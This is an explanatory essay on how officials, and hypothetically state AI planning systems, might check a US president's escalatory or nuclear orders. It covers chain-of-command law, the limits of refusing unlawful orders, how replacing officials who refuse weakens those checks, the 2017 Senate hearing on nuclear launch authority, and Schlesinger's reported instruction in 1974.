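# Where officials and state AI can turn when the head of government orders escalation

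## Why does referring an order upward fail when it came from the top?

In armed forces and civil services, a subordinate who doubts an order normally refers it to someone more senior, who usually knows more, has more responsibility, and can cancel the order if it was a mistake. This is an obvious rule to build into state AI, meaning the systems a government uses to plan, transmit or carry out its decisions. The rule works only if somebody ranks above the person who gave the order. A head of government directs the executive and has no superior inside it, so anyone who doubts that person's escalatory order (one that starts a conflict or raises its level of violence) has to look for an authority above or beside the executive. The problem is most acute in the United States, where the president is head of government, head of state and commander in chief, and is the only person who may order the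 use of nuclear weapons.

Suppose the Pentagon's Joint Staff uses a planning system to turn political decisions into military plans. The president tells it to prepare a surprise air strike, to begin in twelve hours, on a country with which the United States is not at war. The system's rules include the line "refer doubtful orders to higher authority". This order is doubtful because nobody is attacking, Congress has not authorised force, and the system's own forecasts show a high chance of retaliation. So the system refers the order to the general in charge of planning. The general cannot cancel a presidential order and takes the question to the secretary of defense, who cannot cancel it either and takes it to the president. The president confirms the order. The referral has ended with the person who gave the order, and under its rules the system may now proceed. If anything, the order now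 looks sounder, because the log shows a review by higher authority.

Human soldiers can also end up referring an order back to the person who gave it. Under Army doctrine cited in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer 2026), a soldier who receives an order that seems unlawful or immoral should find out more about the order and its intent, which may include asking the person who issued it for clarification. That is sound advice for a lieutenant puzzled by a captain's order, since the captain may have been unclear and has superiors of his own. It does little for an officer when the order came from the president, who has no superior to consult.

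### The chain of command and the chairman

Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the military chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command, such as Central Command, which leads forces from several services in operations. The subsection that sets out this chain begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President". On its plain wording, a president whose secretary balks may go around the secretary. Section 164 supports this reading because it makes each combatant commander responsible to the president as well as to the secretary.

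The country's highest-ranking officer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is outside this chain of command. Section 152 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the chairman from exercising military command over the other chiefs or any of the armed forces. The chairman is the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary under section 151, and prepares military options and reviews contingency plans under section 153. Section 163 lets the president send orders through the chairman and lets the secretary assign the chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but this oversight role confers no command authority.

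The chiefs have some protection for dissent, although the chairman serves at the president's pleasure. If a chief disagrees with the chairman's advice and submits a contrary opinion, the chairman must present both together. Any chief may also make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department, after first informing the secretary. Unlike the planning system's referral, this takes the matter outside the executive branch, but the order still stands.

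The chairman has a somewhat larger role in practice than in law. James Joyner of Marine Corps University explained in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) that orders to combatant commanders ordinarily pass through the chairman, though no law requires it and the chairman has "zero authority to countermand the president". Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College said that nothing stops a president from giving a nuclear order straight to the responsible commander, who would then have to judge its legality alone. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, thought an order that skipped the chairman should itself make the commander suspicious and prompt him or her to investigate. A break with the convention can therefore warn a commander that something may be wrong, but the commander is free to ignore the warning.

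### What the law on refusing orders covers

American military law allows refusal only within narrow limits. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers who counsel troops, reprints the main texts. Under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command risks up to five years' confinement, or death in wartime. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys "at the subordinate's peril". The inference is unavailable only for a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobedience. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful, in practice at the trial of the person who refused it.

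Under the manual, an accused who obeyed an order may plead superior orders as a defence unless he knew the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley tried this defence after the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. The Court of Military Appeals rejected it in 1973, holding that anyone should have recognised an order to kill unresisting villagers as illegal. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives similar examples, such as firing on the shipwrecked and killing prisoners, and says subordinates need not screen orders for "questionable points of legality". Lawyers call an order "manifestly unlawful" if an ordinary person could tell, without research, that it is illegal.

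An unlawful order remains unlawful even when the president gives it. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship on President Adams's instructions, because Congress had implicitly prohibited such seizures.

Soldiers may not challenge the surprise strike on its most obvious legal defects. *Reforming Military Obedience* (Nohle, 2026) explains that soldiers may consider the rules that protect human dignity in war when judging an order, but have no right to refuse because the order violates the international ban on aggression or the constitutional requirement that Congress share in certain decisions to fight. Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army reserve doctor, objected to the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War and was absent when her unit deployed. In her case, the military's highest court confined the duty to disobey to crimes so far beyond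 a commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt". When Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia, the judge declined to rule on whether the deployment was constitutional because that was a political question outside the courts' reach, and the same high court agreed in 2001. A pilot ordered to join the strike could therefore be right that the president had no authority to start the war, and still be guilty of disobedience. If the order were to bomb a hospital full of patients, the pilot could consider the rules that protect human dignity in deciding whether to obey.

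Experts disagree about whether officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. The defence analyst John Pike told Greenberg and Jacobson that the military code requires officers to disobey them. Maurer finds no such requirement in the code, which punishes disobedience of lawful orders, leaves "unlawful order" undefined, and attaches no penalty to obeying an unlawful one as such. Maurer seems right about the text. But the Law of War Manual does instruct troops to refuse clearly illegal orders, and a soldier who carries one out can stand trial for the resulting crime. For atrocities, this amounts to much the same thing as a duty to refuse, but it settles very little about an order to start a war.

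Maurer and Nohle both want to change the law. Maurer would have Congress define an unlawful order to include one that exceeds the constitutional authority of the person giving it, or that conflicts with the powers the Constitution gives each branch. He would keep the presumption that orders are lawful. Nohle would give soldiers a right, enforceable in court, to refuse orders that they honestly and reasonably believe exceed the issuer's legal powers, including orders for aggressive war. The usual objection is that armies need discipline and democracies need armies that obey civilians. Nohle replies that obedience serves democratic control only while commanders stay within the legal limits the public has set, and that people tend to obey too readily anyway. This reply answers the worry about discipline better than it answers the worry that a junior officer would have a few hours to decide questions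 of war powers that judges with months to spare have declined to decide.

### Reckless orders and unfit leaders

Even a perfect law of refusal would address only one possible fault in the president's order, that it is illegal. Suppose Congress had authorised force against the country last year, and the targets are all military. The strike is then lawful, so legal review would not stop it, but it may still be reckless, likely to bring on a far larger war for a small gain. A reckless order calls for somebody with the standing to disagree about policy: an adviser the president listens to, a second official whose consent the order needs, or a legislature that can withhold authority or money.

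A general who refused a direct lawful order from the president or the secretary of defense would be in an odd legal position, because Article 90 punishes disobedience of a superior *commissioned officer* and both of them are civilians. An analysis in Lawfare examines whether such a refusal breaks military law, and finds that the military's criminal justice system can deal with the question only in limited ways. But a president would hardly need a court-martial, since dismissal is quicker.

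The president may also no longer be fit to decide, because of illness, delusion or panic. Examining orders one at a time may then miss the problem, since an unfit leader can give orders that look ordinary on paper. The evidence is in the leader's conduct, so a planning system that sees only tasks and targets has little evidence to judge by. The remedy is to take away the president's authority, because the president keeps it if officials only refuse a single order.

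All of these complaints arose at once in April 2026. About twelve hours before his deadline, President Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Legal scholars cited by Cronkite News (2026) thought carrying out the threat would clearly be a war crime, and former Pentagon officials argued in The Intercept's *With Trump Threatening Genocide in Iran, Military Must Disobey His Orders* (2026) that the armed forces would have to refuse. Both groups were treating it as an unlawful order. Democratic leaders in Congress instead pressed for legislation requiring its approval of further attacks, which would also cover lawful but reckless ones. *Democrats begin to realize that an illegal war...* (Groves, Mascaro and Freking, 2026) reports that dozens of their colleagues wanted the president removed, either by impeachment or under the 25th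 Amendment, which allows the vice president and Cabinet to declare a president unable to do the job. The article judged removal hopeless while Republicans controlled Congress. Trump pulled back and agreed to a two-week ceasefire, so it is unknown whether any of these remedies would have worked in time. The White House later defended the threat as the pressure that had brought Iran to terms.

### Learning of an order, delaying it, countermanding it

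A rule to refer doubts also has to specify what the recipient can do with them. The recipient may be able to learn of the order, delay it, or countermand it. Someone who only learns of it can argue, warn others, or resign in public. Someone who can delay it gains time for better intelligence or a change of mind, but the delay does real harm if an enemy attack is under way. Someone who can countermand it can cancel it with legal effect, so that nobody further down may act on it.

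In the American chain of command, only the president can countermand a presidential order. The chairman will usually learn of a strike and may slow it a little by asking questions, but has no legal power to hold it. The secretary of defense can decline to pass the order on, which delays it until the president calls the combatant commander directly. That commander can decline to carry it out, at personal risk, but the order still stands and his deputy could execute it an hour later. In the planning system's case, the general and the secretary could only have delayed the order.

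### Replacing the people who refuse

If an order still stands after someone refuses it, much depends on whether the person who gave it can also choose who receives it next. The calculation below shows how much, using illustrative numbers that describe no real government.

Suppose three officials must all consent before an order takes effect, and each independently refuses a bad order with probability 50%. The order then passes with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the issuer can dismiss anyone who refuses and appoint a successor who is equally likely to refuse, up to three times for each post, a post blocks the order only if the original official and all three successors refuse. The probability of that is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Each post therefore lets the order through with probability 93.75%, and all three do so with probability 0.9375³, or about 82%.

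| Replacements allowed per post | Order passes if each person refuses half the time | Order passes if each person refuses nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 82% | 4.1% |

Better officials make a bad order much less likely to pass, but even in the right-hand column, three replacements raise its chance of passing about fortyfold. Security of tenure also helps. When each of the three officials has an even chance of refusing, protecting one from replacement cuts the order's chance of passing from 82% to about 44%.

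The calculation assumes that successors come at random from the same pool as the people they replace. An issuer can instead pick compliant ones, and if each of them refuses only one time in five, the order passes almost 99% of the time. Title 10 restricts the pool somewhat by normally requiring a chairman or combatant commander to have held certain earlier posts, but the president may waive those requirements in the national interest. The calculation also assumes that the order goes to people who might refuse. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* warns that AI systems in their place would by default be built to obey. A short deadline works against the issuer, because each dismissal takes time and a twelve-hour window may not allow many.

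A president can easily replace officials on this scale. Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, lists more than a dozen senior officers who have left since February 2025, including a chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, whose branch advises commanders on whether orders are legal. The hypothetical system first turned to the Joint Staff's chief planner, a post that lost two generals in little more than a year. The second was removed in October 2026, while the administration was considering new operations against Iran. The only explanation given was an anonymous remark about a lack of confidence, and there is no public evidence that either man had refused an order. The case of the head of Southern Command is closer to the pattern. Maurer notes that he had expressed reservations about the strikes on alleged drug boats in his region and retired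 early.

One has to go back to October 20, 1973, for a clear case of a leader replacing officials who refused an order until one complied, and that order had nothing to do with war. President Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding White House tapes in the Watergate investigation. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, and he resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and was out of office the same evening. Solicitor General Robert Bork, next in line, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that night. In the calculation, this is a single post with two replacements. If each person is as likely to obey as to refuse, an order gets through such a post 87.5% of the time. Nixon did not pick the replacements himself, because the department's order of succession supplied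 them.

The two refusals did have an effect, mostly on people outside the department. The public protested immediately, members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions within days, and Nixon agreed to give up the tapes that Cox had sought. Leon Jaworski had become the new special prosecutor by early November, and later that month a federal judge ruled Cox's dismissal illegal. All of this came after Bork had carried out the order. An investigation can resume under another prosecutor a few weeks later, but no one could reverse an air strike that had already been carried out.

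## Who could stop a US president's order to launch nuclear weapons?

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a rule known as sole authority. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Some people could still delay it, but how long depends on whether the country is already under attack and how much of the strike the military planned and cleared beforehand.

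### Where sole authority comes from

The rule began as a restraint on the military. In August 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American forces planned to use a third atomic bomb on August 19. When President Harry Truman learned of this, he told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. Truman had known about the weapon for only a few months, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons 2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

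The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under civilian control, and in 1948 Truman refused to turn nuclear weapons over to the Pentagon. He said the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Senator Benjamin Cardin quoted this explanation at a 2017 hearing, whose transcript was published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

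The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* identifies NSC-30, a policy paper whose conclusions the National Security Council adopted in 1948, as the first written version of the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It left the decision to the chief executive, "when he considers such decision to be required". The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy reaffirmed the rule. The Federation attributes the power largely to policy tradition, but notes that people often cite the president's role as commander in chief as its legal basis. The Congressional Research Service treats the power as inherent in that role. On either view, the power does not come from any one statute, which makes it awkward for Congress to change, because a new law would limit a power that presidents regard as theirs under the Constitution.

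Long-range missiles later gave presidents a different reason to decide alone. A missile from Russian territory takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that. Congress could not assemble in that time, and a Cabinet meeting would use up most of it. Cold War planners wanted a president to be able to launch before most of the Soviet warheads landed. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the resulting system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision. Under the rule Truman had used to restrain his generals, military leaders now had no formal way to stop a president from ordering a launch.

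Presidents have mostly restrained themselves. Kos and Gibbons studied each president's experience with the system and found that most were horrified by the existing plans, especially those for all-out nuclear war. Many made nuclear threats but tried to avoid using the weapons. They consulted their advisers but did not always take the advice. This history is comforting, but it covers only fourteen people and is little guide to how a president who was not horrified by the plans would act.

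### How an order becomes a launch

Much of the procedure is secret, but the outline is public. If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who describe the apparent attack and explain the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes one estimate that about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's role in this process.

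If no attack is under way and the president wants to strike, a conference takes place only if the president calls one. Brian McKeon, who once ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Obama, told the Senate committee that he would expect any president to consult at least half a dozen people, including the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the responsible commander. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* explains that a president can legally order a launch without consulting anyone.

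The president then chooses an option. A military aide who is always nearby carries a case known as the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which is responsible for the long-range nuclear forces, to prepare another.

Next the president has to prove his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon, using codes that are reportedly on a card called the "biscuit". General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman would join a "decision conference" to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". The codes confirm only the president's identity, so a president who is drunk, deluded or furious could still use them.

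Once the officers are satisfied, the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Formally, it passes through the secretary of defense to the head of Strategic Command, or to the head of European Command for the shorter-range weapons in Europe. Published accounts disagree about the secretary's role, so Senator Cory Booker asked McKeon in writing to explain who does what. McKeon quoted the chain of command from Title 10 and replied that further details were classified. In any case, the president does not need the secretary's consent.

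Finally, crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers carry out the order. An Air Force rule requires two people to act together, so that no single person can launch a weapon by accident or out of malice. Senator Tom Udall pointed out that the president is the only exception to this rule in the nuclear chain of command.

| Step | Who takes part | Does the law require their consent? | Time if missiles are incoming |
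|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | President, secretary of defense, chairman, other military leaders | No | Under 10 minutes for this and the choice of option, on some estimates |
| Choice of option | President, with the aide and any advisers | No | Included in the 10 minutes |
| Authentication | President and officers at the Pentagon | No, they confirm identity | A share of the remaining minutes |
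| Transmission | Pentagon and Strategic Command | No, they must pass on a lawful order | A share of the remaining minutes |
| Execution | Strategic Command and weapon crews | No, the two-person rule guards against launches nobody ordered | Minutes |

These times are rough. If the president has ten of the thirty minutes to decide, the other steps, including detecting the missiles, take about twenty. Against a submarine-launched missile that arrives in fifteen minutes, the staff would have to rush those steps, or the president would be deciding after the first warheads had landed. A president who starts the process when no attack is under way has no such deadline.

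The communications network also makes it easier for a president to send a launch order than for advisers to object. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke, told Booker that the link carrying the president's orders to strategic headquarters is probably the most secure and reliable part of the network. If the advisers are travelling and an attack is imminent, Feaver wrote, it may be impossible to reach all of them in time.

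### The hearing of November 14, 2017

Senator Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called the hearing, one of a series, because members of both parties had been asking about the president's powers over war, nuclear weapons and international agreements. The Congressional Research Service had told Corker that neither chamber's foreign relations committee had met on nuclear launch authority since 1976. Edward Markey, a Democrat with a bill to restrict first use, had asked for the hearing some weeks earlier.

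President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that summer. Cardin said voters at his town halls kept asking whether a president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls. Chris Murphy said senators feared the president was unstable enough to order a strike wildly out of step with the country's interests. Corker wanted to explore how the system worked, but would not support any change that weakened deterrence or worried allies.

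The witnesses were Feaver, McKeon and General Robert Kehler, a retired Air Force officer who had led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013.

Feaver began with what he called the always/never dilemma. Deterrence requires adversaries to believe that the United States will always be able to strike back, even after a devastating attack. But a single detonation could set off a spiral of escalation, so the country also needs to be sure that nobody will ever use a weapon by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one of these goals tend to undermine the other. If a president delegates launch authority to lower commanders in advance, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer might fire without cause. Coded locks, known as permissive action links, stop a thief or rogue officer from using a weapon, but they could also leave it useless in a war if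 the code never arrived.

Neither half of the dilemma addresses a bad order from the president. The "never" safeguards are meant to stop accidents and unauthorised launches. An order the president gives with the right codes is authorised by definition, however poor the reasons for it, so the forces could carry it out even if the locks and the two-person rule worked perfectly.

Feaver answered the worry about a rash president by distinguishing a response to an attack from a launch the president initiates. If the military wakes the president to report incoming missiles, the president alone decides, within minutes, and Feaver thought everyone on the panel believed the system would carry out the decision. If the president wakes the military, "maybe in an extreme funk", and says "I am angry, and I want something done", many people have to cooperate before anything happens, and they would slow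 things down by asking why. Feaver said a president can only give an authenticated order, not lean on a button by mistake, and people down to the missile silos then have to carry out that order.

When missiles seem to be coming, the useful check happens before the president gives an order. Senator Jeff Merkley listed false alarms from the Cold War and after, including one in 1960 partly caused by the rising moon, one in 1979 caused by a training video, and one in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket led Boris Yeltsin to activate Russia's nuclear briefcase. Kehler later wrote that in the American cases he knew of, operators had spotted the error long before anyone considered an attack. Operators can question a radar reading without disobeying anyone, so the difficulties of refusing an order don't arise.

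A president can also choose to wait. Submarines and bombers exist partly so that enough weapons survive a first attack to retaliate later, and Feaver agreed with Merkley that this removes much of the need to decide within minutes.

A first strike therefore leaves more time for objections than a response to an attack does. It also leaves more to object to.

### What a commander could refuse

Kehler's main reassurance was that the military "does not blindly follow orders". An order to use nuclear weapons has to meet the same legal tests as any other. Necessity requires that the attack serve a legitimate military purpose. Distinction requires forces to aim at military targets and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Kehler had considered it part of his job to apply these tests, with lawyers'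 help, because the crews could not. Early in his career he had spent years in missile launch centres, where he had no way to know whether his assigned target was lawful and relied on the people above him.

Cardin asked whether Kehler could have disobeyed the president if he judged a nuclear first strike disproportionate. Kehler said yes, but conceded that reaching that judgment would be very difficult. Corker then described a call coming out of the blue at a tense moment, with no sign that the National Security Council had discussed the order. Kehler replied that he had never felt he had to check orders with the council. He would have asked questions if a president had skipped the usual consultations, but skipping them would not by itself have made the order illegal.

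Todd Young, a Republican senator, asked whether an officer should refuse a strike only if no reasonable person could think it proportionate, or whether a lower standard is enough. McKeon knew of no strict standard, since courts seldom get such a case, and Kehler said he could not describe one off the top of his head. This is a serious gap, because the manuals' examples of clearly illegal orders are atrocities, and an order to destroy a North Korean missile base with a small nuclear weapon is much harder to judge. Although Kehler's right to refuse looks secure if the order is for a massacre, it looks doubtful for the kind of strike a president is most likely to want.

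The witnesses also left unclear whether an officer could object that Congress had not authorised the war. McKeon thought that starting a war with a nuclear-armed state plainly required a vote of Congress, and that without one the president would lack the authority to order a preventive nuclear strike on North Korea. But the Congressional Research Service sees no legal barrier to first use apart from the laws of war. Feaver said there might already be a basis for fighting North Korea, because the Korean War had ended only in an armistice and the UN Security Council had passed several resolutions since.

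When Murphy asked whether officers would consider the legal authority for an operation, Kehler said "Sure". He later told Tim Kaine that it was up to Congress to work out the extent of presidential authority and then tell the military. McKeon may well be right about the Constitution, but an officer who refused on that ground would be taking sides in an argument that Congress and the presidency have never settled, and American courts have given soldiers no right to refuse for that reason.

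### After a commander says no

Ron Johnson, a Republican senator, asked Kehler what he would have done with a launch order that had not gone through the proper process. Kehler said he would have told the president, "I have a question about this", and "I am not ready to proceed". Johnson asked what would happen then. Kehler said that he did not know exactly, that luckily the scenarios were all hypothetical, and that the human factor would take over. He could imagine asking for a halt even when time was short, but he acknowledged that the decision remained the president's.

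McKeon said the president would probably next call the secretary of defense and tell him to order the head of Strategic Command to act. If that failed, the president could replace either of them. McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis. The crisis might be fairly short, because although a new head of Strategic Command needs Senate confirmation, a deputy is already in place and can take the order without waiting for the Senate.

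A refusal by the top nuclear commander delays the launch, perhaps by a few hours. That could matter a great deal in a first strike, because the president might calm down, the rest of the Cabinet would probably find out, and the deputy would know that a four-star general had just lost his job for refusing. If enemy missiles were already in the air, the same refusal could use up all the time the president had to respond, and it would be much harder to justify.

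Nobody at the hearing could point to a case in which this safeguard had worked. Booker asked Kehler to name any American officers in the past fifty years who had refused an order they considered unlawful. Kehler replied that he did not know of any case in which officers had intentionally been given one, though he had seen many legal concerns raised and settled before an order was issued. McKeon described a combatant commander who saw a doubtful order coming on a non-nuclear matter and began questioning the Pentagon's lawyers months ahead. "Four-star generals are not shrinking violets", he said. His example is good evidence that lawyers get involved early when planning is slow, but a president acting on impulse would not leave months for consultation.

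The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts about a nuclear order to lead more often to consultations and changes to the order than to a refusal. Lawyers might persuade a president to choose a smaller weapon or drop a target near a city. Such a change could save many lives, but the United States would still have started a nuclear war. At his confirmation hearing to lead Strategic Command, General John Hyten described the job as advising the president, who has the authority to order a launch.

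### When the lawyers have already approved the strike

Legal review is weakest for the options already in the president's playbook. Kehler explained that planners resolve the legal questions before adding an option, so that a president can just pick one. This makes sense when missiles are half an hour away, but it also means that a president can best avoid an argument by choosing a ready-made plan.

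In a hypothetical case, planners prepared a strike several years ago with a few small warheads on missile bases in a hostile country, to be used if that country attacked an American ally with nuclear weapons. Lawyers approved it because the bases were military targets and destroying them would prevent further launches against the ally's cities, an advantage that outweighed the expected civilian deaths. The president now orders the same strike when nobody has attacked anyone. The plan still passes the test of distinction because the targets are still military. But necessity and proportionality have to be judged again, because the advantage that justified the deaths may no longer exist.

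Booker asked Kehler in writing whether there would be any legal review if the president chose a prepared option. Kehler answered that every option undergoes legal review, whether planners write it before a crisis or during one, and that more discussion would be appropriate if the situation was "completely different" from those in the plan. Under that test, the commander should stop and call the lawyers about the invented strike. But Kehler was describing good practice, and he did not mention any rule that would hold the order until the lawyers had finished.

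The president could also make the situation look less different by saying that secret intelligence shows the hostile country is about to launch. When Johnson asked whether any process existed for deciding when an attack was imminent, Kehler answered that early intelligence warning of an attack, as opposed to radar tracks of missiles already flying, was "not precisely defined". McKeon's clearest example of an imminent attack was missiles on launch pads, along with good intelligence that the enemy meant to fire them at the United States and was not just testing. Many cases fall between that and the mere possession of missiles. A commander who doubted the president's claim would have to dispute the intelligence before he could argue that the order was illegal.

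Markey did not trust the generals to refuse. Near the end of the hearing, he said the people who would have to resist had "pretty much been hired by the President" and would offer no real resistance to a president who insisted. Appointees do sometimes refuse, as Richardson and Ruckelshaus refused Nixon, who had appointed them. But Markey's point is a sound reason not to depend on appointees to refuse, and the many dismissals of senior officers since February 2025 have strengthened it.

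A launch requires many people, but most of them see only a valid order and a set of instructions, so their number is also a weaker safeguard than Feaver's point suggests. A missile crew does not know whether the president consulted anyone, what the intelligence showed or whether the head of Strategic Command objected. McKeon thought this was right, because the burden of deciding should fall on the secretary and the four-star officers, not on a 23-year-old lieutenant. Only the advisers on the call, the secretary, the commander and their lawyers know enough to object. If the president leaves most of them out, the only people left who could object may be one general and his lawyer.

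### Why the witnesses were wary of a new law

Still, none of the three witnesses recommended that Congress change the president's launch authority. Kehler was mainly concerned about deterrence. He argued that nobody can foresee every scenario, so a limit written for one might leave the country unable to act in another. Allies might doubt American protection, and conflicting signals could confuse or paralyse the crews at a critical moment.

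McKeon's objection was more lawyerly. Before the hearing, he had struggled to find a principled way to limit the commander in chief from inside the executive branch. When Udall proposed that the vice president or some other official be required to approve a first strike, McKeon replied that "hard cases make bad law". A rule that Congress wrote because it distrusted one president would bind all later ones. He much preferred that Congress defend its existing power to decide on war, and he reminded the senators that presidents will always be inclined to say they can act alone.

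Feaver worried that people lower down would find ways around cumbersome rules, and that their superiors might not know about or understand the workarounds. He was also the most open to reform of the three. He and other academics had been discussing extra checks for cases in which there is plenty of time, without changing how the US responds to an attack. He thought such ideas deserved study even though they raised constitutional questions. Most of all, he wanted better communications and missile defences to allow more time for decisions.

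These are good reasons to leave a president free to answer an attack, but weaker reasons to leave a president free to launch a first strike with no deadline, which was Markey's complaint. The witnesses' reassurance is also in tension with deterrence. Kehler thought the public, allies and adversaries should all be reassured that officers will question an illegal order. Marco Rubio, who also thought adversaries should be unsure when America might strike first, did not want "bunker lawyers" disobeying every order they disagreed with. James Risch went further, telling North Korea directly that the president would decide quickly and that lawyers arguing about proportionality would not get in the way. If Risch was right, much of what Kehler had told the committee that morning would matter little in a crisis.

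### The dispute over the illegal-orders video

At the end of the hearing, Kehler suggested better training on the safeguards and said he had raised the legal issue to remind everybody that the military does not follow orders blindly. Eight years later, six members of Congress gave troops a similar reminder, and the government tried to punish them for it.

In November 2025, Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Maggie Goodlander, Chris Deluzio and Chrissy Houlahan released a 90-second video addressed to members of the armed forces. All six are Democrats and veterans of the military or the intelligence services. Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "You can refuse illegal orders." They did not name a specific order, according to ABC News (2026). But the video came out during a dispute between Congress and the administration over strikes on alleged drug boats,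 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Kelly's statements "seditious". Michigan Public (2026) reported that in January 2026 Hegseth moved to censure Kelly and announced a review of his retirement grade, which could have cut his rank and pension, and that Kelly sued a week later. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Justice Department separately tried to indict Kelly and the other five. The government could threaten Kelly's rank because it considers military retirees still subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

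On February 12, 2026, Richard Leon, a federal district judge in Washington, granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while the case went on. The government appealed on February 24, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment for call to resist* (2026). A three-judge appeals panel heard the case on May 7. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that Judges Nina Pillard and Florence Pan seemed likely to side with Kelly, while Judge Karen Henderson appeared sympathetic to the government.

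The government's case depended on reading the video as advice to disobey lawful orders. According to Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly*, Pillard rejected that reading at the argument, telling the government's lawyer, "He never did say those words." Kelly had said in public roughly what Kehler, also a retired officer, told the Senate in 2017. A general deciding whether to question a launch order would know that a defense secretary had treated a plain statement of the rule as sedition.

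Leon's injunction protects what a retired officer says in public, but not a serving head of Strategic Command who tells the president that he is not ready to proceed. The president can remove that commander the same day.

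## Did the secretary of defense place himself between Nixon and the armed forces in 1974?

Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger probably did place himself between Richard Nixon and the armed forces, at least where troops were concerned. In the last weeks of Nixon's presidency, he seems to have told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to bring him White House orders before anyone acted on them. Schlesinger said so more than once, and two senior officers remembered something similar, but nobody has found a written order. There is much less evidence for the better-known story that he told commanders to check nuclear launch orders with him first.

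By the summer of 1974, Nixon was facing impeachment over Watergate. One fear was that he or an aide would call soldiers or Marines to Washington to keep him in office. Another was that Nixon, who was reportedly drinking and distraught, would order a nuclear strike. Later accounts often conflate the two, but an instruction about troops would not necessarily have covered missiles.

### Where the story came from

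The surviving messages from the handover are bland. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, the most sceptical account, describes three sent to American commanders. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent one on August 8, the day before Nixon left office. He asked for more vigilance and, rather obscurely, urged commanders not to be eager to carry out the order. The other two went out over Schlesinger's name on August 9 and did not mention checking orders. One passed on Gerald Ford's thanks to the armed forces, and the other promised the new president their loyalty.

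The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the transition records that on August 9 Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, under procedures dating from the Eisenhower administration. Papers on this subject therefore reached an archive, which counts against the nuclear version of the Schlesinger story, but only slightly, because a secretary going behind the president's back would be unlikely to write it down.

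About two weeks after Nixon left office, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him at once of any order from the White House and to do nothing without his approval. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, the opening chapter of the Pentagon's official history of the period, the source was Schlesinger himself, who had talked with reporters at a lunch. Ford was furious, and in his 1979 memoir he called Schlesinger's conduct "inexcusable" and wrote that to suggest commanders might take part in illegal action was "to stab our armed forces in the back".

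*The Decline of Détente* (Poole 2015), a shorter Pentagon study, adds that somebody had assured Ford that Schlesinger took no such measures. Ford thought about dismissing Schlesinger but wanted continuity at the Pentagon. The assurance is weak evidence, since few people would have known what Schlesinger said to Brown in private. Schlesinger knew, but he had a motive to exaggerate, because the story made him look like a guardian of the Constitution. Still, he stood by it for decades, even though it had helped turn Ford against him.

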